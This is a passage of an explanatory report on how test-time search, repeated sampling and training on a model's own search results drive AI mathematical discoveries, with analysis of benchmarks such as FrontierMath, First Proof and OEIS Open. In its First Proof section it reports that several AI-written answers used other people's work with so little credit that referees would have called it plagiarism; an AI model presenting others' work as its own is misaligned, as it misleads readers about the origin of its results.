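For the Qwen models, the method came within four points of GRPO in mathematics and did better in programming, which the GRPO training hadn't included. The large advantage on Phi-3.5-mini is weak evidence, because GRPO training made that model worse at programming. A low temperature alone gave most of the gain in mathematics, 19.4 of the 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

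With many attempts per problem, the method's success rate on MATH500 converged to the base model's, as expected from sharpening. These results are good evidence that most of the single-attempt gain from a modest GRPO run was already available in the base model.

They don't show the same for R1. The GRPO model in this comparison averaged 671 tokens per answer and its base model 600, while R1 wrote thousands. The sampling method would take much more computation at such lengths. It generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for a 679-token answer, and with the same settings this factor grows in proportion to length, to about 130 for 10,000 tokens. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), one of several follow-ups, uses the model's uncertainty to guide the resampling. The original method also favors solutions to which the model assigns high probability, so it won't help on a problem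 where the most likely solutions are wrong.

### Budgets of millions of tokens

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, performed with far more computation than usual. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Each run had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the text became too long, the model summarized the earlier part and continued.

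A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was correct. In half the runs, the model learned after each submission whether it was right. The researchers also calculated what would happen if they divided the largest budget among ten independent runs and counted a problem as solved when any run succeeded:

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain, in points | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
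|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |

The gains on the last two are small partly because evaluators already use large budgets for them. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this work, reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those two by about 25%. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, increasing it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. The mathematics result covers 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two problems.

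Of these four benchmarks, ten shorter runs helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools. But a user would still have to recognize the correct answer among the ten runs. On FrontierMath, dividing the budget helped only when the total was close to 10 million tokens. Three of the newer models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse with ten shorter runs than with one long run. They seem to benefit more from continuing one attempt than from starting over on these problems, although 12 problems are too few to establish that.

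The gains usually stopped because a model ran out of different answers, well before it ran out of tokens. The researchers ended a run when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On FrontierMath, 30% of runs ended this way even when the model had feedback that its answers were wrong, while 5% used up their token budget. Within three submissions, models got 90% of the benefit of resubmitting. A different setup might get better results from the same models, for example by steering each attempt toward a new approach.

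The plateau also depends on the model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while most of the later ones were still improving at larger budgets. The effects of training and test-time compute are therefore hard to separate, because whatever developers changed between generations also made models better at using computation. Those changes could include better pretraining, so the difference between generations isn't evidence about post-training alone.

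The largest budgets mattered most on long tasks. In AISI's tests of hacking skills, models solved about 8% of the shorter tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours with a budget below 30 million tokens. Across hacking and software tasks, AISI found that the tokens needed grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. A low score at a small budget may therefore mean only that the model ran out of tokens.

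### Is it brute force?

Brute force means trying candidates without guidance until a checker accepts one. If AI's mathematical discoveries came from brute force, they would show what computers can do with enough tries but be little evidence of a model's abilities. Two results from the summer of 2026 are good tests of whether they did.

The first concerns the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 conjecture about polynomial maps, such as rules that turn three numbers into three others using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how it stretches small regions. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map can be reversed near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed, so two different inputs never give the same output.

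On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable. With $w=1+xy$, the map is

$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix} w^3z+y^2w(1+3w)\\ y+3xw^2z+3xy^2(1+3w)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$ and $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ both give $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. Anyone can check the two outputs by hand. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) reports that a computer algebra program can verify the counterexample in seconds, and that others confirmed it within hours in the proof languages Lean and Isabelle. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) describes the Isabelle proof and notes that the announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

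The map was easy to check but much harder to produce. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The determinant of a map like this could have a degree as high as 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and here all of them have to be zero. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. Even if each coefficient could take only three values, there would be about $10^{172}$ maps to try.

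This rules out blind search but not a search guided by structure. Mathematicians later explained the map by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product is a cubic, which usually splits into three linear factors, and any of the three could have been the linear polynomial. That is why three different inputs can give the same output (the third is $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$). A search limited to maps built this way would have far fewer candidates. We can't tell from the finished formula whether Claude started from that idea or tried many kinds of structure. Either way, choosing a promising family of maps takes mathematical knowledge that a quick checker doesn't supply.

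In August, Anthropic described a result about the Riemann zeta function that took a great deal of trial and error. The function's zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) describe how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, still unproved at the time, states that all the zeros relevant to the primes lie on a certain line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

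An Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. The employee asked it to try again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of Claude that each worked on part of the task. They ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments. The employee contributed little beyond encouragement such as "keep going". The successful proof combined two recent lines of research with a paper from 2000. Claude later worked with another employee to produce a Lean proof.

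The 650 failures are very few for a blind search, though they make this look more like brute force than the Jacobian result does. Claude also had no quick test for success, because numerical checks can expose a false claim but can't prove a bound that covers infinitely many zeros. To make progress, it had to judge which incomplete arguments were worth pursuing. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.

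Claude used a large but not extraordinary amount of computation. It wrote 31 million tokens over both sessions, while AISI allowed up to 30 million for a single run on one software task, including the text the model read. According to Anthropic, the second session went much deeper than the first, which suggests that serial work mattered more than the number of ideas. But the second session also had the subagents, more encouragement and perhaps better luck, and one success isn't enough to tell how much each of these contributed, or how much post-training did.

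## Training a model on what its own search has found

A frozen model doesn't improve as it searches, so if it needs a thousand attempts to prove one theorem, it will probably need another thousand to prove a similar one. Developers can instead train the model on what the search found, then search again with the improved model. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, uses the term "expert iteration" for methods that turn checked search results into training data. RLVR is similar but uses a small search, perhaps eight or 16 attempts per problem.

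### How repeated rounds add up

The cycle has three steps:

1. The model searches for solutions to many problems, and a verifier picks out the correct ones, including some that the model rarely produces.
2. Training makes those solutions more likely.
3. The improved model searches again and can now solve harder problems.

Suppose a proof needs three unusual moves, A, B and C, and the model produces each one only once in 1,000 attempts. It will then produce the whole proof once in a billion attempts. Suppose also that two easier problems are available, one needing only A and the other needing A and B. The model gets 10,000 attempts at each problem, and training on a success makes the newly found move appear in half of its later attempts.

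| Round | Moves needed | Success rate without training | Success rate after earlier rounds | Chance of success within 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | A, B | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2,000 | 99% |
| 3 | A, B, C | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 4,000 | 92% |

The three rounds use 30,000 attempts. If the model spent all of them on the hardest problem without training, it would have about a 0.003% chance of solving it. But the example assumes that suitable easier problems exist and that a move learned on one problem carries over to the next. Without the problem that needs A and B, the model would have only about a 0.5% chance of solving the hardest one after the first round.

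### What Go had that mathematics lacks

DeepMind's Go programs showed that this kind of cycle can surpass human play. AlphaGo first learned from human experts' games, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, while training reinforced the strategies that won (Hassabis, 2026, *From games to biology and beyond*). In 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game, which commentators thought was a mistake, proved decisive about a hundred moves later. AlphaGo had estimated that only 1 in 10,000 human players would have chosen that move, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025).

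So a program that only imitated people would have had a very small chance of playing move 37. AlphaGo needed search and self-play to identify it as a good move.

AlphaZero, a later program, is stronger evidence because it learned Go, chess and shogi without human games. It started from random play and knew only the rules. In each position, it searched ahead from its network's suggestions and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training taught the network to prefer the moves the search had chosen and to predict who would win, so the next search started from better suggestions. Training clearly made the program more capable, even though the untrained version could have played any of AlphaZero's winning games by chance.

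Go has exact rules, so a program can look ahead without mistaking what a move does. Every game has a clear winner. The program can also practice without limit by playing itself, which always gives it an opponent of equal strength.

Mathematics written in Lean also has exact rules, but its outcomes aren't always as clear as a win or loss in a game. A complete proof is a definite success, but when a search fails, the statement may be false or its proof may just be longer than the search could reach. The biggest difference is that mathematics has no opponent to practice against, so developers have to get suitable problems from somewhere else.

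Yue and colleagues estimate that a language model has around $10^{10{,}000}$ possible answers to search, compared with $10^{768}$ possible sequences of moves in Go. They suggest that models might get past their current limits by building on earlier attempts, getting feedback before a solution is complete, and training on more varied problems.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind had already combined several of these ideas in AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean. A position is a list of statements still to prove, along with the facts available for proving them. A move is a tactic, a Lean command that might simplify a statement, split it into parts or prove it. In a proof that every whole number is even or odd, for example, the first tactic might introduce an arbitrary whole number $n$, leaving the program to prove that $n$ is even or odd. Lean carries out each valid tactic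 and rejects the others.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) explains that the system's neural network suggests tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains, and a tree search uses both to decide which lines to follow. Each step lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need proof, the search starts with the part that looks hardest.

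AlphaProof's network learned from code and mathematical text, then from human-written Lean proofs. There were too few of these proofs for practice on AlphaZero's scale, so DeepMind fine-tuned its Gemini model to translate about a million ordinary-language problems into Lean. This produced about 80 million formal statements, according to Chen and Jiang. Mistranslations did little harm because they were still precise statements that AlphaProof could practice on. The system tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, so false ones were useful too. It concentrated on problems it had not solved or had solved only sometimes, and it searched longer on those it repeatedly failed to solve.

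DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for high-school students. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the system solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither program solved either of the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the programs took up to three days on a problem, while students had two sessions of 4.5 hours.

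AlphaProof kept training during the contest. It generated variations of each problem, proved some of them, and trained on those proofs until it could solve the original. A discussion in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2024) gives examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, such as proving a statement only for even numbers, for rational numbers or for numbers below some limit. These variations played the same role as the easier problems in the three-move example. Chen and Jiang write that such training often produced proofs that the general model could not find even after days of searching.

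AlphaProof reportedly needed fewer search steps on the same problems as its training went on. Its network had apparently learned to suggest moves that it once needed a search to find. *Reap* (2026), which uses tree search to train a small open prover with 1.7 billion parameters, describes a similar drop in interactions with the search.

In 2025, experimental systems from DeepMind and OpenAI surpassed AlphaProof's result, reaching gold-medal level within the contest's time limits and working in ordinary language, according to Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. The strongest systems for research mathematics are now typically agents built on general-purpose models, according to Aarhus University, whose mathematician Gergely Bérczi worked on AlphaProof's successor. So a specialized prover isn't the only way to get strong results, although the general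 models have also had a great deal of reinforcement learning.

### Training on one open problem

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained a model on a single problem with no known best answer. Their method, TTT-Discover, ran for 50 rounds with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. In each round:

1. The method picked earlier solutions to build on, favoring those with high scores but also some it had rarely tried to improve.
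2. The model wrote 512 new attempts.
3. A program scored the attempts, and training made the best ones more likely.

A run cost about $500. Because only the best solution mattered, the training maximized

$$J_\beta=\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

instead of the average score. Here $R$ is an attempt's score, and a larger $\beta$ puts more emphasis on high scores. If 99 attempts score 1 and one scores 2, a $\beta$ of 5 gives that one attempt 60% of the total weight.

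One of the test problems, which Paul Erdős posed in 1955, asks how to divide the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two equal groups. For each difference $k$, one counts the pairs, with one number from each group, that differ by exactly $k$. The aim is to keep the largest of these counts as small as possible. The researchers also tried two problems about autocorrelation inequalities, which limit how evenly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself, as well as problems in programming and biology:

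| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | 25,600 separate attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Speed of a program on an H100 chip, in microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
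| Programming contest on geometry (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

TTT-Discover also beat the best human score in a scheduling contest and beat the standard methods on a benchmark for cleaning up genetic data. It only matched the record for packing circles into a square, and it did not significantly beat the best human entries in a second chip-programming contest. In the geometry contest, it started from an AI-written program that would already have placed fifth.

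The same model made the separate attempts without any extra training. On the Erdős problem, these attempts beat the previous record by more than a third as much as TTT-Discover did. Part of TTT-Discover's improvement therefore came from the model and the number of attempts.

An experiment on the H100 task tested training and building on earlier solutions, separately and together. With neither, the best program took 5,352 microseconds. Training alone reduced this only to 5,274, while building on earlier solutions without training reduced it to 2,061. Using both reduced it to 1,203, faster than the best human program. When the model built on earlier solutions but was trained to raise its average score instead of its best one, the time was 1,986, only slightly better than the 2,061 without training. The results come from one task, but they suggest that training helped much more when the search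 also built on earlier solutions.

*Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover from the company Harmonic that also learns while it works. If it fails to prove a theorem, it retrains on records of its failed searches and tries again. Its developers report that the prover solved difficult problems that their base model had not solved with the same search budget. This fits the definition of expansion, unless the compute used for retraining counts toward the budget.

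These methods are post-training, because they change the weights. They are also test-time compute, because they change the weights after the problem is posed, in order to answer it. A comparison should therefore count all the computation that went into an answer, including any training on that problem. The same issue can arise with ordinary training. In the Lean forum discussion, Jason Rute suggested that a DeepSeek prover might have tried its test problems repeatedly during reinforcement learning, though he was unsure. If it did, its reported number of attempts would leave out much of the search.

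TTT-Discover needs scores that improve gradually, so it can't train directly on a proof that is simply right or wrong. AlphaProof gets around this with variations of the problem, some of which it can solve before the original.

### Where the cycle can stall

Training on successful solutions can make a model's attempts too similar, so the next search finds little new. Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, gave a DeepSeek prover 32 attempts at each of 244 theorems, and it proved 42. It proved no more with 64 attempts. Burton then made the prover begin its proofs in 15 different ways, which raised the number of theorems proved within 16 attempts by 45%. So the model could still find other proofs, but ordinary sampling rarely produced them.

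Training can also reward variety directly. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to a method like TTT-Discover. The bonus rewards unlikely tokens that lead to changes in the model's internal state that a second network fails to predict. With it, average results over three runs improved on five of six mathematical problems, and the model's programs differed more from one another, although differently worded code can still use the same idea. Even without the bonus, variety didn't steadily decline, and on the Erdős problem it was higher in the last quarter of training than in the first.

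A shortage of suitable problems is harder to fix. *MathDuels* (2026), a benchmark in which models write problems for one another, describes the "central design challenge" as generating problems that are hard, well-posed and possible to check. Lean makes this easier because a practice theorem doesn't need a known proof, but the theorem can still be trivial or teach the model nothing useful.

*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) shows that a well-chosen easier problem can help a model solve a harder one. A model had failed every attempt at 98 hard problems. When the prompt for each problem included one easier subproblem, the model solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. However, the subproblems were based on an analysis of solutions to the original problems, and open problems have no known solutions to analyze.

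Models can also write useful practice problems from the question alone. *Asking the Right Questions* (2026) reports that stronger reasoning models write much better ones, so a model might get better at writing them as it improves. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) tested a full cycle in Lean, with one model acting as solver, problem writer and guide. When the solver's attempts became too similar, the problem writer could lose its training signal, probably because the solver then either always or never solved a given problem, which gives little information about how hard it was. A better training objective for the solver helped keep the cycle going, as did basing new problems on unsolved ones and rewarding the quality of the new problems.

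None of this supplies new mathematical concepts. Chen and Jiang point out that AlphaProof worked on problems whose concepts were already in Lean's library, while research often requires new definitions.

Errors in the checker do the most damage on the hardest problems. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one in 1,000 wrong answers. If a model solves a problem half the time, about 0.1% of the accepted answers will be wrong. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, about 91% will be wrong, and training will mostly reinforce mistakes. Lean largely avoids such errors for proofs, but scores in other fields can be misleading even when a program calculates them correctly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that their improved score on the genetic data doesn't guarantee that the method is better for biology.

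Mistranslating the target problem is also more serious than mistranslating a practice problem, because it could lead to a correct proof of the wrong theorem. People therefore need to check the target statement, even if a model translates everything else.

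## Open problems as a test: success rates and comparison with earlier models

Many benchmark scores are hard to interpret because a model may have seen the answers in pretraining or guessed them. Unsolved mathematical problems largely avoid both difficulties, because there is normally no published answer to memorize and a correct proof is too long to guess.

Mathematicians can overlook a published answer, though. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, GPT-5 had only found solutions that were already published.

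Even a proof that really is new shows only that a model could solve one problem. It doesn't show that earlier models couldn't, or that the model would solve the next problem of similar difficulty. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, points out that reports of AI breakthroughs usually leave out how many problems the model tried, how much mathematicians guided it, and how other models do on the same problems. A fair test would therefore

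- fix the problems in advance
- count every failure
- state how much computation and human help the model gets
- give earlier models the same problems on the same terms

The number of failures matters because a developer can get a long list of discoveries from a low success rate. A model that solves 1% of hard open problems will solve about ten if it tries 1,000. An older model that solves 0.5% would have solved about five. If nobody runs the older model, the ten results look like a new ability.

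### The unit distance conjecture

The first AI result to impress many mathematicians shows why the comparison with earlier models matters. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about $2n$ pairs, because each point has four neighbors and each pair contains two points.

A different spacing does better. The number 1,105 is a sum of two squares in four ways: $4^2+33^2$, $9^2+32^2$, $12^2+31^2$ and $23^2+24^2$. In a grid of whole-number points, each point away from the edges is therefore exactly $\sqrt{1105}$ from 32 others. Shrinking the grid by that factor turns those distances into 1 and gives about $16n$ pairs. Larger grids can use numbers with more such sums, and the number of pairs reaches

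$$n^{1+c/\log\log n}$$

for some positive constant $c$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better, meaning that for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, the number of pairs stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough.

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the model found an infinite family of arrangements with $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number.

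The grid's points correspond to the numbers $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are integers. The model replaced these with larger number systems from algebraic number theory, projected onto the plane. In a suitable sequence of systems of increasing dimension $d$, the number of points $n$ grows roughly like $A^d$, and the number of unit-length steps from each point grows like $B^d$, with $A$ and $B$ fixed. Each point therefore has roughly $n^{\log B/\log A}$ unit-length steps, a fixed power of $n$, which no square grid achieves.

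The proof is 18 pages long. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument uses a deep theorem that wasn't yet in Lean's library. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, whom OpenAI had asked for comments, wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of this one.

Then the mathematician Xiao Ma got the same disproof from GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already publicly available. Erik Hoel, who read the transcript, describes Ma's hints in *Dumbo Could Already Fly* (The Intrinsic Perspective). Ma told the model that a disproof was known, asked it for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to develop one of them. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April, about a month before the announcement, so the model can't have learned the disproof in training.

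Hoel argues that a discovery is weak evidence about a new model's abilities unless someone checks that earlier models couldn't have made it. Without that control, the result could come from running a model on many open problems until it solved one, from a problem that happened to be easy for AI, or from better prompting. He compares the new model to Dumbo, the cartoon elephant who believes he needs a magic feather to fly. On this view, the older model could already solve the problem with a hint, and OpenAI's training merely removed the need for one. Hoel accepts that some earlier version must have been unable to solve the problem, but nobody knows which.

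The hints did give the model information. Mathematicians had mostly expected the conjecture to be true, so knowing that a disproof exists avoids a lot of wasted effort. Ma also chose which idea to pursue. Hoel replies that a program could do all of this by telling the model that the problem has been solved and having it pursue every idea in turn. If the answer is unknown, the program would have to try both "proved" and "disproved", but that only doubles the computation.

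Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier. He and Hoel could both be right. Suppose that without hints, GPT-5.5 Pro would find the disproof once in 1,000 attempts and the internal model once in ten. The older model could then make the discovery, as Hoel says, but the newer one would be 100 times as likely to make it on each attempt. We can't estimate either rate from a single success with hints. That success also isn't evidence about base models, since GPT-5.5 Pro had already been through a lot of post-training.

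### Ten results in August

OpenAI gave more information about its next batch of results, but still didn't compare the model with earlier ones. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results from an internal version of Astra, which OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. They include new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture about infinite groups, and a proof that a basic problem in lattice cryptography is hard even to solve approximately. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of an existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result.

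The $2,000 excludes failed attempts. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes Brown as writing that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success, though it had not spent much on any of them. theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumor on the social network Mathstodon that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. If the rumor was right and failures cost as much as successes, the total cost was closer to $100,000 and the success rate was about 2%.

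Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample, gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable. Within 24 hours, he had solutions to five, including Connes's conjecture and the lattice problem. He reported that he used a generic prompt and gave the model no internet access or human guidance. The two models found essentially the same argument for only one of the five, so Fable probably hadn't seen OpenAI's proofs.

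The replication's five successes do not show whether Astra was a great advance on existing models, though some people concluded that it was and others that it was not. OpenAI had chosen the list from problems Astra solved, which biases the comparison in Astra's favor. Suppose two equally good models each have a 50% chance of solving each of 20 problems. The first solves about ten. If the second then tries only those ten, it solves about five. A fair comparison would require running Astra and the existing model on every problem that OpenAI tried, including the ones Astra failed to solve.

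One of the ten proofs extended earlier work by Henry Yuen, a theoretical computer scientist. About a month before the announcement, Yuen had given the problem that the proof solved to GPT-5.5, which didn't make much progress. He didn't know then that the problem could be solved, so his attempt is a better guide than the later ones to what researchers could get from the older model, though it covers only one person and one problem.

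Alpöge's experiment shows that public models could do more mathematics than anyone had asked them to do. Some of the discoveries in 2026 therefore came from people giving models the right problems, and a discovery can come well after a model could first have made it.

### Problems with known answers

Tests with known answers make it easier to compare models. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. The hardest group, Tier 4, originally had 48 problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of them, or 31%, up from the previous record of 19%. OpenAI had access to 28 of the problems and their solutions, but this doesn't seem to have helped, since the model solved five of those 28 and ten of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept private.

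Scores then rose quickly. In early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points*. On a revised version of the tier, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Fable 88%. Scores that high make it hard to tell the best models apart, a problem known as saturation.

More attempts by the older models would probably not have produced scores like these. When GPT-5.2 Pro set its record, all the models tested until then had together solved only 17 of the 48 problems. The comparison is rough. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so some of the earlier failures may have been correct answers that the grader rejected.

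First Proof comes closer to research because each batch has ten questions that arose in mathematicians' own work. The mathematicians had found proofs but not yet published them. OpenAI ran an internal model on the first batch in February 2026, and judged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of the ten attempts were probably correct. It had thought a sixth was correct too, until outside mathematicians found otherwise.

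OpenAI ran this test while the model was still in training. The model could already solve two of the problems when OpenAI first tried it, and it solved at least three more as training continued, two of them two days apart. Because the problems stayed the same while the weights changed, this looks like direct evidence that training added solutions.

OpenAI says its process was not a properly controlled evaluation. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts, and for some problems they picked the best of several proofs. Later versions of the model therefore benefited from more attempts and better advice as well as more training. Running the first version again with the same advice would have shown how much the extra training contributed.

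The second batch had stricter rules, and experts refereed the answers of four systems: GPT-5.5 Pro and three more elaborate setups. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. For three problems, a system's argument differed from the proof the problem's author had in mind. Several answers used other people's work with so little credit that the referees would have called it plagiarism if a human had done it.

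### Open problems chosen in advance

Epoch AI also made FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of problems that nobody had solved. According to *SqueezeBench* (2026), the benchmark had a pilot in January 2026 and expanded to 50 problems on July 31. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose solutions have a particular pattern of symmetries, called $M_{23}$. Mathematicians believe that such a polynomial exists but have never found one, and a program can quickly check a candidate.

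Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduced the benchmark, is a kind of preregistration. The mathematicians who contributed problems rated in advance how important a solution would be, from moderately interesting to a breakthrough. They also estimated how long the best-placed human would need for an even chance of success, from one week to ten years, though many considered these estimates little better than noise. Epoch AI listed beforehand when it would discount a success, such as when a little-known paper already contained most of the solution, or when a supercomputer ran a conventional search for a month.

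The earlier models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, made little progress on the open problems, though they could usually solve easier variants with known solutions. Sometimes they recognized a problem as open and gave up. That may be why GPT-5.5 Pro did better when told that someone had already disproved the unit distance conjecture.

The benchmark can't rank models, because Epoch AI removes a problem once anyone solves it. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, it is meant to supply a "denominator", to show how common AI successes are among problems that mathematicians care about. Adamczewski notes that between 10% and 40% of the problems may have no solution in the required form, and that Epoch AI dropped two in July because their checking programs weren't reliable enough.

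Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, avoided these difficulties by using Lean. His benchmark, OEIS Open, has 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A model can resolve a conjecture by proving or disproving it. With a limit of $50 per conjecture and one attempt at each, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. On a random subset of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, resolving 44%.

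These are high rates for open problems, but most of the conjectures had probably received little attention. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. For 47%, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no references. The researchers who first collected the conjectures had also told a model to leave out famous problems and favor ones that looked suitable for automatic proof.

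OEIS Open is more useful for comparing methods. AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system that evolves a population of partial proofs and calls AlphaProof to fill the gaps, had earlier tried the same conjectures and resolved 9% of them at a similar cost per solution. Adamczewski used a simple loop in which a model could run commands, edit files and check its remaining budget. Giving the model access to 476,000 mathematics papers didn't improve the results, and neither did a more complicated loop with subagents.

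A simple search with a newer model did better than an elaborate search with an older one. The elaborate search, AlphaProof Nexus, used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out two to three months before GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. We can't tell how much of the difference came from the models, because nobody ran the simple search with Gemini 3.1 Pro or AlphaProof Nexus with a newer model.

Each tenfold increase in spending on a conjecture raised the share resolved by around ten percentage points, with no clear plateau at $200. The newest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did only a few points better than the generation before them. With 100 conjectures, sampling error alone is about five points, so the newer models may be no better on this kind of problem.

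FrontierMath Erdős is a much harder test and comes closest to meeting the conditions for a fair one. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalog of Erdős's problems, selected 68 that he considered difficult and significant. All were open as of August 2026. The models could try each problem only once, spending at most $300 and three days on it, and had to write their proofs in Lean without human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

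Taken alone, two against zero could easily be luck. But Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the setup. Counting all its attempts, it solved five problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
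| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, and each success cost less than the $300 available to the other models. The other four models tried each problem once, and all eight attempts failed. If each attempt had an even chance of success, all eight would fail only about 0.4% of the time. This is better evidence of a difference between models than the May and August announcements provided, although one attempt per problem is weak evidence about any one of the four.

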